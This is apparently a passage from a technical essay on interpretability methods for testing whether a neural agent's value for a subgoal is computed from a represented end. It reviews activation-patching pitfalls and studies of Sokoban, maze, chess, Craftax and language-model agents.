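| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Key's value |
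|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, gem worth 10 | 10 | 0 | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| Ordinary, worthless gem | 0 | 0 | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| Gem worth 10, direction patched from worthless | 5 | −5 | 7.29 | 0 |
| Gem worth 10, direction patched from 20 | 15 | 5 | 7.29 | 14.58 |
| Gem worth 10, all units patched from worthless | 0 | 0 | 7.29 | 7.29 |

The patched network matches network A exactly, including the doubling that the size condition requires. Unit 1 differs between the runs and unit 2 affects the output, but only the patch connects them. Replacing the whole layer, as in the last row, recreates an ordinary run with a worthless gem, and the key keeps its stored value, which shows that the patch's result is misleading.

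Makelov and colleagues found this in a real language model, GPT-2 Small. The model had to name the recipient in sentences where, for example, Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to Mary. They ran distributed alignment search in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute little. Patching the direction found by the search cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent on average. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the effect fell to 13.5 per cent. Patching the entire layer slightly strengthened the preference for the right name.

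Such directions are easy to find because the layer has 3,072 units but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on anything later in the network. The search even found one after the researchers had replaced the layer's weights with random numbers.

Makelov and colleagues got a very different result in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The three patches reduced the preference by 141, 128 and 124 per cent there. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model now favoured the wrong name on average. They therefore recommend searching at bottlenecks like the residual stream, which information cannot bypass.

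Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that a sound direction can fail the test of removing the disconnected part. In the original toy network, the hidden units hold x, 0 and x and the output weights are 0, 2 and 1, so the network copies its input through the third unit. When Wu and colleagues removed the part of that unit's direction that the output weights ignore, and then patched from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the output was 1.8 instead of 5.

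This figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. If it is rescaled to length 1, as in Makelov and colleagues' code, the patch gives the full 5, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to worsen the result. The illusory direction also gives 5, because only one direction affects the network's single output. The toy network is therefore too small for this test to distinguish a sound direction from an illusory one. Patching the whole layer is a more convincing check.

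Wu and colleagues also point out that the 46.7 per cent effect changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A model whose probability for a name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 has lost about half its preference for that name without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a job, and that three with an effect this size would together change the answer. Partial effects count when measuring a computed share, so the graded measure seems better here.

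The layer may still contain two real pathways whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because it would have to be true of a great many layers. The result of the criterion is the same either way, since a layer whose pathways cancel transmits no net effect from the gem to the key.

### Activity outside its normal range

In the toy network, the patch sets unit 2 to −5, although no maze moves it from 0. Later layers learned to handle the activity that occurs in training, so their response to anything else may be poor evidence of how they normally work. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) write in *Parasite Features* that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* separates harmless departures from normal activity, which do not affect later layers, from pernicious ones, which activate pathways that are inactive in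 natural runs.

Researchers can check for this by recording the range of values that ordinary runs take along each direction the next layer reads, then seeing whether the patched runs stay within that range. When Makelov and colleagues made such a comparison, they found that their layer's output barely distinguished between the two orders of names before the patch, but distinguished them strongly, and the wrong way round, afterwards.

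Some novelty is unavoidable, because the test deliberately combines a screen that shows a valuable gem with an end representation that encodes the gem as worthless. A patch can also mislead when it keeps the activity within the normal range, because it can move the activity to a state that the network reaches only in quite different mazes.

### Edits that go straight to the action

A direction in an agent's activity may simply make it turn left. If the key is on the right, a patch along this direction makes the agent leave the key, even though the key's value inside the network is still 7.29. We can recognise such a patch because it changes the agent's action preference but not its value output or its plan. It will also make the agent turn left when there is a pebble on the right, and will send the agent towards the key in a mirror image of the maze, where the key is on the left.

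The mirror test would not rule out a direction that specifically means "leave the key". To check for this, researchers can hold the value signal at its old level and see whether the patch still changes the action. If the agent has no value signal apart from its action preference, they can use mazes where the key doesn't fit. Changing the gem's worth should make no difference there, but a patch that acts directly on the action would still lower the agent's preference for taking the key.

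*Parasite Features* shows how a search can produce this error by joining two directions that the network uses for unrelated purposes, one that separates the inputs and one that steers the output. The researchers searched a language model that knows English grammar for a rule it surely doesn't follow, that a sentence about a man takes a singular verb and a sentence about a woman takes a plural one. A linear translation only slightly more flexible than a rotation seemed to find this rule. Swapping the information about gender then shifted the model towards plural verbs.

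The same method found an apparent "carry the one" variable in a model that adds two-digit numbers, which is a much more plausible thing to find. Two checks count against it:

- **Removal.** Deleting the two dimensions that supposedly held the variable reduced accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1.
- **Mapping the plane.** The researchers moved runs to points all over these two dimensions and recorded how the output changed. Natural sums with and without a carry lay apart along one diagonal, but only movement along the other diagonal changed the answer. For a genuine variable, which recorded whether a subject was singular or plural, natural sentences already lay in the region for their own output.

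Sutter and colleagues could also attach the carry information to changes other than 10 in the answer. This suggests a control for the maze in which researchers run the same search for a dependence that makes no sense, such as the gem's worth deciding which way the agent turns at an unrelated junction. If that search succeeds as well as the one for the key, neither result is much evidence that the network computes what the search was looking for.

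### A shared input

If a red lamp affects the end and the key separately, blocking the path from the end representation will reveal this. The same problem can arise inside the network when researchers patch too early a layer. An early layer may contain activity that represents a dull grey gem, and this activity could feed both the end representation and a stored rule to ignore keys when grey gems are around. Patching it would then lower both the end's value and the key's value, as it would in a planner.

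If the effect persists when researchers patch the early layer but hold the end representation at its original value, at least part of the effect bypasses that representation. Another check uses source runs in which a number on a sign gives the gem's worth and the gem's colour does not indicate it, so a rule about grey gems would not apply.

Patching a whole layer is the best check for dormant pathways because it prevents researchers from creating an artificial combination of directions. But it is prone to this error because it also copies everything else that differs between the two runs, including the gem's appearance. Neither the narrow patch nor the whole-layer patch is good evidence unless the two agree.

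### Later layers that compensate

An intervention may also miss a real dependence because later layers compensate for the change. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts and measured what each later layer then contributed to the original answer. A later attention layer often contributed more, and other late layers that normally suppress the leading answer suppressed it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these changes made up for about 70 per cent of the lost contribution to the answer.

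Some researchers had suspected that networks learn to do this because of dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

In the maze, compensation on this scale would make a planner look like an agent with mostly stored values. Suppose that, without compensation, patching the end representation would remove the key's whole value of 7.29. If later layers restored 70 per cent of it, the value would fall only to 5.10, and the computed share would appear to be 0.3 instead of 1. Taking the replacement activity from real runs does not prevent this, since McGrath and colleagues did that and still found compensation.

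To check for compensation, researchers can compare the patch's total effect with its direct effect, measured with later layers held at their original activity. A large direct effect with a small total effect indicates compensation. But freezing the later layers can also hide a real plan. McGrath and colleagues' layer-by-layer comparison avoids this problem by showing which contributions grew after the patch.

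The later layers can also affect the result. If they reread the gem's worth from the screen, the key's value still depends on the end. They might instead use a stored value of 7.29 whenever the computed one is missing. In that case, scrambling the end representation would leave the key's value at 7.29, but a clear signal that the gem is worthless should still bring it to 0.

### Several copies, and the wrong direction

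A network may represent the gem's worth in more than one place. If it averages three copies, changing one of them to 0 lowers the key's value from 7.29 to 4.86, and the computed share comes out at a third. If it uses the highest copy, changing one or two of them to 0 has no effect.

Information can also be spread so thinly that patching one part of the network is not enough. Wu and colleagues looked for the order of the names in GPT-2's individual attention heads. Patching a single head never produced a successful swap, and patching the two most important heads together worked less than 20 per cent of the time. The remedy in both cases is to patch many places at once. Wu and colleagues ranked the heads by importance by leaving out one at a time, then added them back in that order until the swaps worked.

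Third, a patch can fail because the researchers relied on a probe that found a direction the network doesn't use. In Makelov and colleagues' illusory direction, the disconnected part distinguished the two orders of names better than the part that could affect the output. Wu and colleagues cite a similar finding in GPT-2 XL, where some single neurons responded strongly to a concept but had little or no effect on tasks that involved it.

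Searching for a direction by its effects solves this problem, but it is also how researchers come across dormant pathways. Comparing a narrow patch with a whole-layer patch helps to narrow down the explanation:

| Narrow patch | Whole-layer patch | Explanations to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Key's value falls | Falls | A real end representation, or a shared input |
| Falls | No change | A dormant pathway, or pathways that cancel |
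| No change | Falls | The wrong direction, or information spread across the layer |
| No change | No change | A stored value, copies in other layers, or compensation |

### The verdict depends on the translation

All these checks assume that researchers have a reasonable way to translate the network's activity into quantities such as the gem's worth. If the translation is unrestricted, even the network that stores one value for the key when the gem is valuable and another when it is worthless counts as a planner. This follows from a theorem by Sutter and colleagues in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

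The argument has two main steps. First, every maze produces a different pattern of activity in each layer, so a flexible enough translation can identify the maze from the pattern and assign the right g and p. Second, for every possible output, some pattern in that layer produces it. When a researcher changes g in the planner's formula, the translation can therefore select a pattern that makes the network give whatever answer the formula predicts. Every swap then succeeds because the translation does the planning.

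The theorem also assumes that the network gives the same answers as the formula when nobody intervenes. This would exclude network B, which disagrees with the formula about worthless gems. In practice the assumption offers less protection than it seems to, since flexible translations also fitted an algorithm to language models too small to do the task.

One reply is that a translation should work on cases it wasn't fitted to. Sutter and colleagues fitted a translation on sentences with one set of names, and it failed on sentences with another set. Researchers could likewise fit the translation on some gems and locks and test it on new ones. This requirement is worthwhile but isn't a complete answer, because some of the flexible translations did generalise to new examples of a familiar kind.

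Another check is to allow only linear translations. In a model with 410 million parameters, the fit of a linear translation improved roughly as the model learned the task, which suggests that the translation was detecting something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively persuasive but say they can't justify it formally. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no one who had shown a non-linear representation playing such a causal role in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks do have non-linear representations that play one.

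*Parasite Features* weakens this reply, because its authors prove that linear translations can produce spurious matches too. Suppose one direction separates two kinds of run and another switches the output. Let s be the largest spread within either kind along the first direction, and d the least distance of any run from the dividing point. Let t be the level at which the second direction switches the output, m the furthest that any ordinary run extends along it, and q the smallest distance between an ordinary run and that level. A linear translation can join the two directions if

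q / s > (m + t) / 2d

The condition is easier to meet when the runs form tight, well-separated clusters (small s and large d). Such clusters also make a probe accurate, so spurious matches need more careful checking when the network represents the gem's worth very cleanly.

Geiger and colleagues accept that whether a network carries out a computation depends on which translations are allowed. They argue that the choice should follow from what the explanation is for, especially from how well it generalises and predicts. They also require that a representation can be wrong, which suggests a test that doesn't involve editing the network's activity. An agent will sometimes mistake a painted gem for a real one. If it really represents its end, the key should then have the value it would have if the gem were real. A translation that only recovers the true maze from the activity would never reveal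 such a mistake.

### Whether there is a single right explanation

Even with the translations fixed, several explanations may fit the same network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* listed every valid explanation of some small networks trained on logical functions. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), that search found many circuits (sets of components that produce a behaviour) that made no errors, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that matched each network. The number of valid explanations grew steeply with network size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports signs of the same problem in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

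*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative groups were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This is a reason to include maze levels where the agent clearly prefers the key. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in circuit analysis and concluded that the evidence is not robust to changes in them.

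These findings need not undermine the criterion, which concerns whether the key's value depends on the gem and the link. Two different circuits can share that dependence. *Explanation Multiplicity* cites work by Bayat Makou and colleagues in which structurally different circuits carried out the same computation. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement between a network and a formula under interventions doesn't settle where in the network each quantity is located. Equally good explanations that gave different computed shares would undermine a verdict, so researchers should repeat the analysis with other reasonable choices and report the range of shares.

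### The end that nobody listed

Researchers can show that a value is at least partly instrumental by finding one end it depends on, but to show that it is terminal they would have to rule out every end the network might represent. If the key's value persists after the loss of both the gem and the coin in the cupboard, the agent may still value the key as a means, either to keep its options open or to pursue something that no person would think to name. Batson's experiments on altruism had the same difficulty, because removing the fear of other people's disapproval did not remove the fear of God's disapproval.

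Researchers studying a network can start from the value signal and look for any activity that changes it, whether or not they know what that activity represents, instead of listing possible ends and testing each one. They can also keep the activity that registers the key and replace everything else with activity from other runs. If the key's value hardly changes, it did not depend on any end that differed between those runs, unless later layers compensated.

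Neither method is complete. Activity that changes the value signal may represent an end, but it may also represent something like the distance to the key, so researchers still have to interpret it. Replacing activity with activity from another run doesn't change how the network represents an end that has the same worth in every run. For example, if an agent collected keys to please an overseer who was always watching, the replacement activity would represent the same overseer as the original.

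Unlisted ends matter more when more of the value is left to explain. In the invented results over 200 levels, 1.1 of the original 7.3 remained after the end patch. If contributions from different ends add up, unlisted ends can account for at most that 1.1, or 15 per cent, so the value is mostly instrumental. When the computed share is close to 0, unlisted ends could account for almost all of the value. The accurate claim is then that the value did not depend on the gem or the coin, which is weaker than claiming that it is terminal.

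Testing a longer list of ends helps, but it brings back the risk of false positives. With 40 irrelevant candidates and the usual 5 per cent threshold, about two will appear to matter by chance, and a flexible search for each candidate will raise that number. Each candidate therefore needs its own whole-layer patch and a test on levels that the search did not use.

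## What has been found in game-playing agents

Researchers have looked inside agents that push boxes, run through mazes, play chess and survive in a simplified version of Minecraft. Most asked whether a trained network plans at all, which is slightly different from asking whether it values a step because of where the step leads. Their results are still relevant to the criterion, since a network that plans needs something like an end representation and a link, but they provide much more evidence about some of the four conditions than about others.

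### Planned moves in Sokoban

A Sokoban level has four boxes and four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. A box on its target is the end, and the pushes that get it there are subgoals.

Bush and colleagues studied an agent that is a three-layer recurrent network and runs through its layers three times before each move. The agent was not given a model of the game in training, which leaves open whether the trained network plans at runtime.

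The moves that Bush and colleagues decoded with probes usually formed routes between boxes and targets. These routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, and several could grow at once. In some levels the agent first planned an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, and the decoded plans became more accurate during those rounds. A network that looked up a stored route would gain little from standing still, so this is good evidence that the agent works out its route as it goes.

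The researchers then edited the agent's plan in levels that had a short route and a long one. They added the direction that a probe had learned for "never goes here" to the squares of the short route, and the direction for the first move of the long route to one square. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same, random directions | Agent pushes the box the long way | Same, random directions |
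|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions varied widely in their effect, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so some of them quite often drove the agent off the short route. The result for boxes is therefore fairly weak in the first layer but hard to dismiss in the third.

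All these edits change the plan but not the target. They show that the plan controls what the agent does, so it is a sensible place to look for the value signal. But they do not directly test any of the four conditions, because a network that stored a fixed route for every board and followed it would respond in the same way. Bush and colleagues also give examples of the agent planning in levels where walls appear and disappear, which partly tests the link without such edits.

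### How the plan forms

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed a network of the same design in much more detail. Its hidden state consists of 96 *channels*, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. After inspecting all the channels by hand, the researchers concluded that 59 hold the plan directly, so it can be read without a probe.

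They call these *path channels*. A high number on a square in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Other path channels hold the agent's own steps or combine several directions. Some channels cover roughly the next 10 steps and others cover steps 10 to 50, which lets the network plan two different pushes over the same square at different times.

To check these labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while doing it to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. The larger size of the first group could explain part of the difference, but 37 path channels chosen at random still cut the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

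Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take. Edits to the box-movement channels succeeded 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for edits along probe directions. For the agent's own movements, the rates were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent. The 53.2 per cent figure probably understates how much these channels matter, because they affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was. They think the probes did worse because they had also picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan.

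Since the channels have plain meanings, the weights between them are readable too. The network builds a plan in roughly four steps:

1. It marks a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. Small blocks of weights, called plan extension kernels, lengthen these marks one square at a time. They work forward from boxes and backward from targets, and they favour going straight over turning.
3. Obstacles produce negative activity. The kernels carry it back along the path, which prunes the last few moves and lets another route grow.
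4. Where two routes compete for a square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Part of the link is in the kernels, which encode which square a push leads to. Kernels are weights, so patching activations cannot replace this part. The rest comes from the walls, and the study's edits to wall activity come close to a link test. In one large level, the network's plan ran into a wall and backed out. When the researchers forced the negative activity at the wall to be positive, the network planned a path straight through it. They repeated the edit on cases, drawn from 512 levels, in which part of a plan had faded next to negative activity. The edit kept that part from fading 85.1 per cent of the time in long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in short-term channels, where negative activity has other uses.

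So the plan depends on internal information about which squares are passable, much as the link condition requires. But the test is not clean, because the same channels hold both the plan and the information that a square is blocked. The researchers therefore in effect changed the value of one square and observed its neighbour.

The best evidence on the end condition comes from reading the weights. They connect the picture of a target to the first marks of a backward path, so the target's position can directly shape the plan. The same kinds of channel and kernel appeared in four more networks with different starting weights. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), a study of AI agents that do research, breaks the Sokoban findings into separate claims, such as that plans grow from both ends of the route and that the agent revises an infeasible route. Its claims about probing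 and plan formation concern how the agent represents and builds a plan, and they do not establish what happens to the plan when the end changes.

### A value signal that ignores the cost of steps

Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the activity in the path channels works somewhat like a value function. Positive activity spreads along the path from targets, negative activity spreads along it from obstacles, and the network takes the route where the activity is stronger. This makes the path channels the best candidate for a value signal in any of the agents discussed here.

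The signal differs from a planner's values in one respect, because the path channels do not record length. Training gave 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box on a target, and took away 0.1 for every step, so a planner would value a short route above a long one. The network still usually takes the shorter route, because a short path joins up first and then suppresses the competing paths.

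The researchers started the network with two unfinished plans in its hidden state, one for a route 13 squares long and the other for a route 7 squares long. When both plans stopped two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer route. When the long plan stopped three squares short and the short plan two, it chose the shorter route. If each square takes one step, the long route incurs 0.6 more in penalties, but the value signal did not reflect this difference.

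This counts only mildly against the size condition, because the network would rarely reach such a state on its own, and in ordinary levels the signal should rank routes much as a planner would. It also isn't evidence that the pushes have stored values. The preference for short routes comes from how fast plans grow, which is an unusual but workable way to account for route length.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and describe the agent as a mesa-optimizer, meaning a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They describe this reasoning in unusual detail. Their evidence that the pushes get their value from a represented target is less direct because, like Bush and colleagues, they edited the represented plan rather than the target.

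### Moving the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, edited the represented end itself. Their agent came from the same group as the keys-and-chests agent. It had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between them, it reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time.

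About halfway through, the network has 128 channels laid out like a coarse map of the maze, and eleven of them are active where the cheese is. In 200 mazes, the researchers replaced the activity in these eleven channels with activity from another maze, while the agent's input remained the original maze. They then checked the agent's preferred move at the junction where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge. The move changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

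It is hard to tell from the 40 per cent how much of the agent's choice is computed from the cheese's position, because even a perfect planner has no reason to change its move if both positions of the cheese lie down the same corridor. The 11 per cent suggests that the channels also carry information other than the cheese's position.

In a much smaller edit, Mini and colleagues set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value at a chosen place on the map, and the agent often went there. They measured the effect as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step along the direct path to the chosen square. In mazes 13 squares across, this mean was 0.647 after editing one channel and 0.695 after editing all eleven. Putting real cheese on the square worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found.

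They also recorded the difference between the network's activity with cheese and without it, and subtracted that difference while the agent was running. This made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese at the junctions of 100 mazes. Adding the difference instead had no effect. Of the studies here, this one comes closest to devaluation, although the edit mostly seems to stop the agent from noticing the cheese rather than make the cheese worthless to it.

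The study therefore tests the end condition for the end's location and presence, and the agent passes in part. Because the screen never changed, the results also support the path condition. The researchers did not alter the network's information about the walls, so the link condition remains untested. The evidence on size is unfavourable, because the agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after allowing for the length of the walk, whereas a planner's choice would depend only on that length.

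These mazes also contain very little that could serve as a subgoal. Nothing like a key lies on the way, so the only intermediate step to the cheese is passing a particular junction. The researchers inferred the junction's value from the agent's next move, without a decoded route like the one in Sokoban. The agent may work out a path to the cheese, or it may only have learned to turn towards cheese that is visible nearby.

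### Looking ahead in chess

Chess offers better subgoals, because a strong player often gives up a piece to gain something two moves later. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate. Losing the knight is useful only because it leads to checkmate.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies how the network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero finds such moves. The engine normally uses a separate program to search through possible continuations. The researchers switched that program off and used only the network, which has 109 million parameters and chooses a move after a single pass over the board. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version doesn't.

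They counted the opponent's reply as the second move, so the rook's checkmate is the third. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered the best move, then patched activity from the changed board into the original, one square at a time. In the middle of the network, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55.

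Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting one number in that head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Stopping the network from using information about what the piece could do after the third move reduced the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained network.

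These results strongly support the path condition, since the network's preference for the first move depends on activity about a later one. They do not separate the end from the link, because a change to the board might stop the rook from reaching its square or might let the king escape once the rook is there. They also cannot test the size condition, because every checkmate wins the game and there is no less valuable kind to compare it with. The researchers chose puzzles that probably require looking ahead, so the results are weak evidence about the network's ordinary moves.

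Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play at a time and did not check whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this on 609 puzzles in which the network did not clearly favor either of two good first moves. Patching the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as expected if the network values each first move by what follows it. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although the seventh was close to the limit of how far ahead the network seems to look.

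Cruz concedes that the experiments cannot settle whether this is real planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The answer may matter less for the criterion than it seems to. Suppose the network has only learned to recognise positions where a sacrifice lets a rook give mate, and recalls the rook's move from memory. The sacrifice still has instrumental value if the network's preference for it depends on that represented mate. A pattern would count as a stored value only if it led directly from the board to the sacrifice, and the patching results make it unlikely that such a pattern fully explains the network's choices in these puzzles.

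### When the computed answer loses

A later study shows why evidence of a computed value isn't enough to predict what an agent will do. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off which move the same chess network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the last. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, nearly half of which ended in checkmate.

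Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles and found much the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. The network still represented the later moves and used them, which suggests that looking ahead had not failed. However, its late layers shifted towards safe play. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3 per cent involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent the network played a quiet move instead.

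To test whether caution was responsible, the researchers edited the activity in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The edited network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had solved before the edit. The network's training target does not explain the caution. The search that generates this target put an average of 93.1 per cent of its weight on the correct move when the researchers ran it on the forgotten puzzles.

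In the terms used here, the network computes a value for the sacrifice, but something else outweighs it. This is like network C with the sign of the stored part reversed. A researcher who looked only at the chosen move would conclude that the mate had no influence, while one who looked only at the middle layers would expect the network to play the sacrifice. Measuring the move's log-odds avoids both mistakes. In one forgotten puzzle, cutting the connection from the third move reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent, so the mate was still making that move more likely even though the network didn't choose it.

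In 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the network's separate value output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose. The two outputs conflict less than this figure suggests, because the researchers played each move before computing the value, which left one step less to look ahead. Still, the result confirms that a value output and an action preference can disagree in a real agent.

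It is unclear whether the caution is itself a stored value. Sandmann and colleagues describe it as a learned prior that works well in ordinary games, but they do not know how the network implements it. The network could store a fixed negative value for giving up pieces. The caution could also depend on threats that the network represents afresh in each position, in which case avoiding a sacrifice would be a means to keeping the king safe.

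### Changing goals in Craftax

Craftax, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft, has many kinds of end, whereas Sokoban, mazes and chess each have one. The player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters, and some tasks depend on others. Mining iron, for example, requires a stone pickaxe. In 2025, *Searching for Goals* reported an attempt to find and change the goals of a Craftax agent, a transformer with about 5 million parameters trained for a billion steps.

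The first method was to look for goals in the agent's activations. Probes trained on these activations very accurately predicted the next achievement the agent would complete, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with, but so did probes trained on the raw observation. Adding the probes' learned directions to the agent's activations did not change what it pursued.

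The second method was to change the agent's weights. The researchers trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, each with one new reward, such as for killing cows, making torches or placing stone on water. They transplanted only the weights that had changed most in a copy into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1 per cent of the total, was enough to make the original do as well as the retrained copy on the new task. When they transplanted the weights for two tasks together, the agent mostly pursued both.

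These results look like evidence of stored values, because no goal turned up in the agent's activity and a few changes to the weights gave it a new one. *Searching for Goals* leans toward this reading, suggesting that the transplants strengthen task-specific reflexes, but it calls the results inconclusive on whether the agent contains goal information that someone could use to control it. I think they are inconclusive too, for reasons that concern both methods.

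A Craftax agent's surroundings and inventory often make it obvious what to do next, so comparing the probes with the raw observation has the same weakness as it would in a maze where the gem's colour shows its value. The failed steering is only slightly more informative, because a probe can find a direction that the network doesn't use.

We also can't use the transplants to distinguish a planner from a network with stored values. Suppose network A stores the gem's value of 10 in a single weight that feeds its end representation. Setting that weight to 0 lowers the key's value from 7.29 to 0, but the network still computes the key's value from the end representation. Network B could also store its 7.29 for the key in a single weight, and setting that weight to 0 would have the same effect. We should therefore expect a small transplant to change behaviour in both cases.

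Another problem is that the transplanted weights could contain a separate stored value for every step, because a copy that learned to make torches had practised the whole task, including gathering the wood and coal. The original agent may also have learned such values from the beginning, because Craftax rewards many of the intermediate achievements the first time the player completes them.

A different transplant would be a more informative test. Researchers could retrain a copy to collect iron in worlds where it always starts with a stone pickaxe, so that it never practises making one. They would transplant the changed weights into the original agent and start it without a pickaxe. If it works harder to make one than it did before the transplant, and does so only when there is iron nearby, the pickaxe probably gets its new value from the iron. If it just walks up to the iron without trying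 to make a pickaxe, the transplant has strengthened a reflex to approach iron.

### The missing experiment

The studies differ in what they changed, and together they leave a gap:

| Study | What the researchers changed | What they measured | Conditions tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues | The planned moves | The route taken | None directly |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | The planned moves, and the effect of obstacles | The next action, and nearby parts of the plan | Link in part, and size in one case |
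| Mini and colleagues | The represented position of the cheese | The next action | End and path, for position only |
| Jenner and colleagues | Activity about later moves | The preference for the first move | Path, with end and link mixed together |
| *Searching for Goals* | The weights | Success at new tasks | None |

Researchers can read and edit a Sokoban network's plan, but they have not edited the end it represents. They have edited the end in maze agents, where they cannot read a plan. The missing experiment would move the target that a Sokoban network represents and check whether its planned pushes follow. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports perhaps the nearest attempt, in which patching activity from runs with a moved goal or a moved agent into a language model changed none of 456 actions.

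Taufeeque and colleagues have already done much of the preparation for such a test by identifying eight channels that activate mostly on targets. Researchers could build a level where one box can go left or right, record these channels' activations with the target on the right, and patch them into a run with the target on the left. If the network computes the pushes from these channels, its path channels should start to represent a route to the right, and the agent should then push the box right.

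The patch may fail even if the network does plan from its target. The part of the network that processes the picture of the board sends the target's position to the path channels again in every round of computation, so the old target would keep starting new paths. Researchers would have to change that signal as well. The target's contribution to it is easy to isolate because this part of the network is linear, but changing that whole contribution would amount to moving the target on the screen, which is an ordinary behavioural test. Researchers would learn more by changing the eight channels and the incoming signal separately, then together, and measuring how far the plan shifts each time. Moving the represented position of a wall that lies on neither route would serve as a control.

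Moving a target tests whether the plan depends on where the end is, but not on what it is worth. Testing for dependence on worth would require a new agent, because every target in the existing agents' training was worth the same. The new agent would be trained on levels with one box and two targets of different colours, whose worths vary from level to level and appear on the screen as numbers. If the pushes have instrumental value, swapping the two represented worths should switch the route to the other target. Reducing both to zero should leave the agent with no reason to push the box, and any activity remaining in the path channels would be the part of the value that doesn't come from the targets.

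## Applying the test to language models

In Sokoban, the end is a square on the board, and researchers know what it would mean to move it. A language model's end may instead be a sentence in its instructions, something it just wrote, or a tendency encoded in its weights during training but not stated in any text.

A language model reads text and predicts the next *token*, which is a word or part of one. It acts by writing commands, such as UP or LEFT. Many models write out their reasoning first, and every token they write becomes input for predicting the next one.

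An end is easiest to change in the prompt. A user's statement that nobody wants the file any more is a devaluation, and it requires no access to the model's activations. Language models can also write out their reasoning, unlike the game-playing agents, so researchers can stop a model halfway, change a sentence such as "the door is locked, so I need the key", and let it continue. If the end is in the weights, there is no sentence to change. For example, a model trained to please whoever scores its answers might represent that aim whenever it answers but never mention it. Values computed from that aim could still be instrumental.

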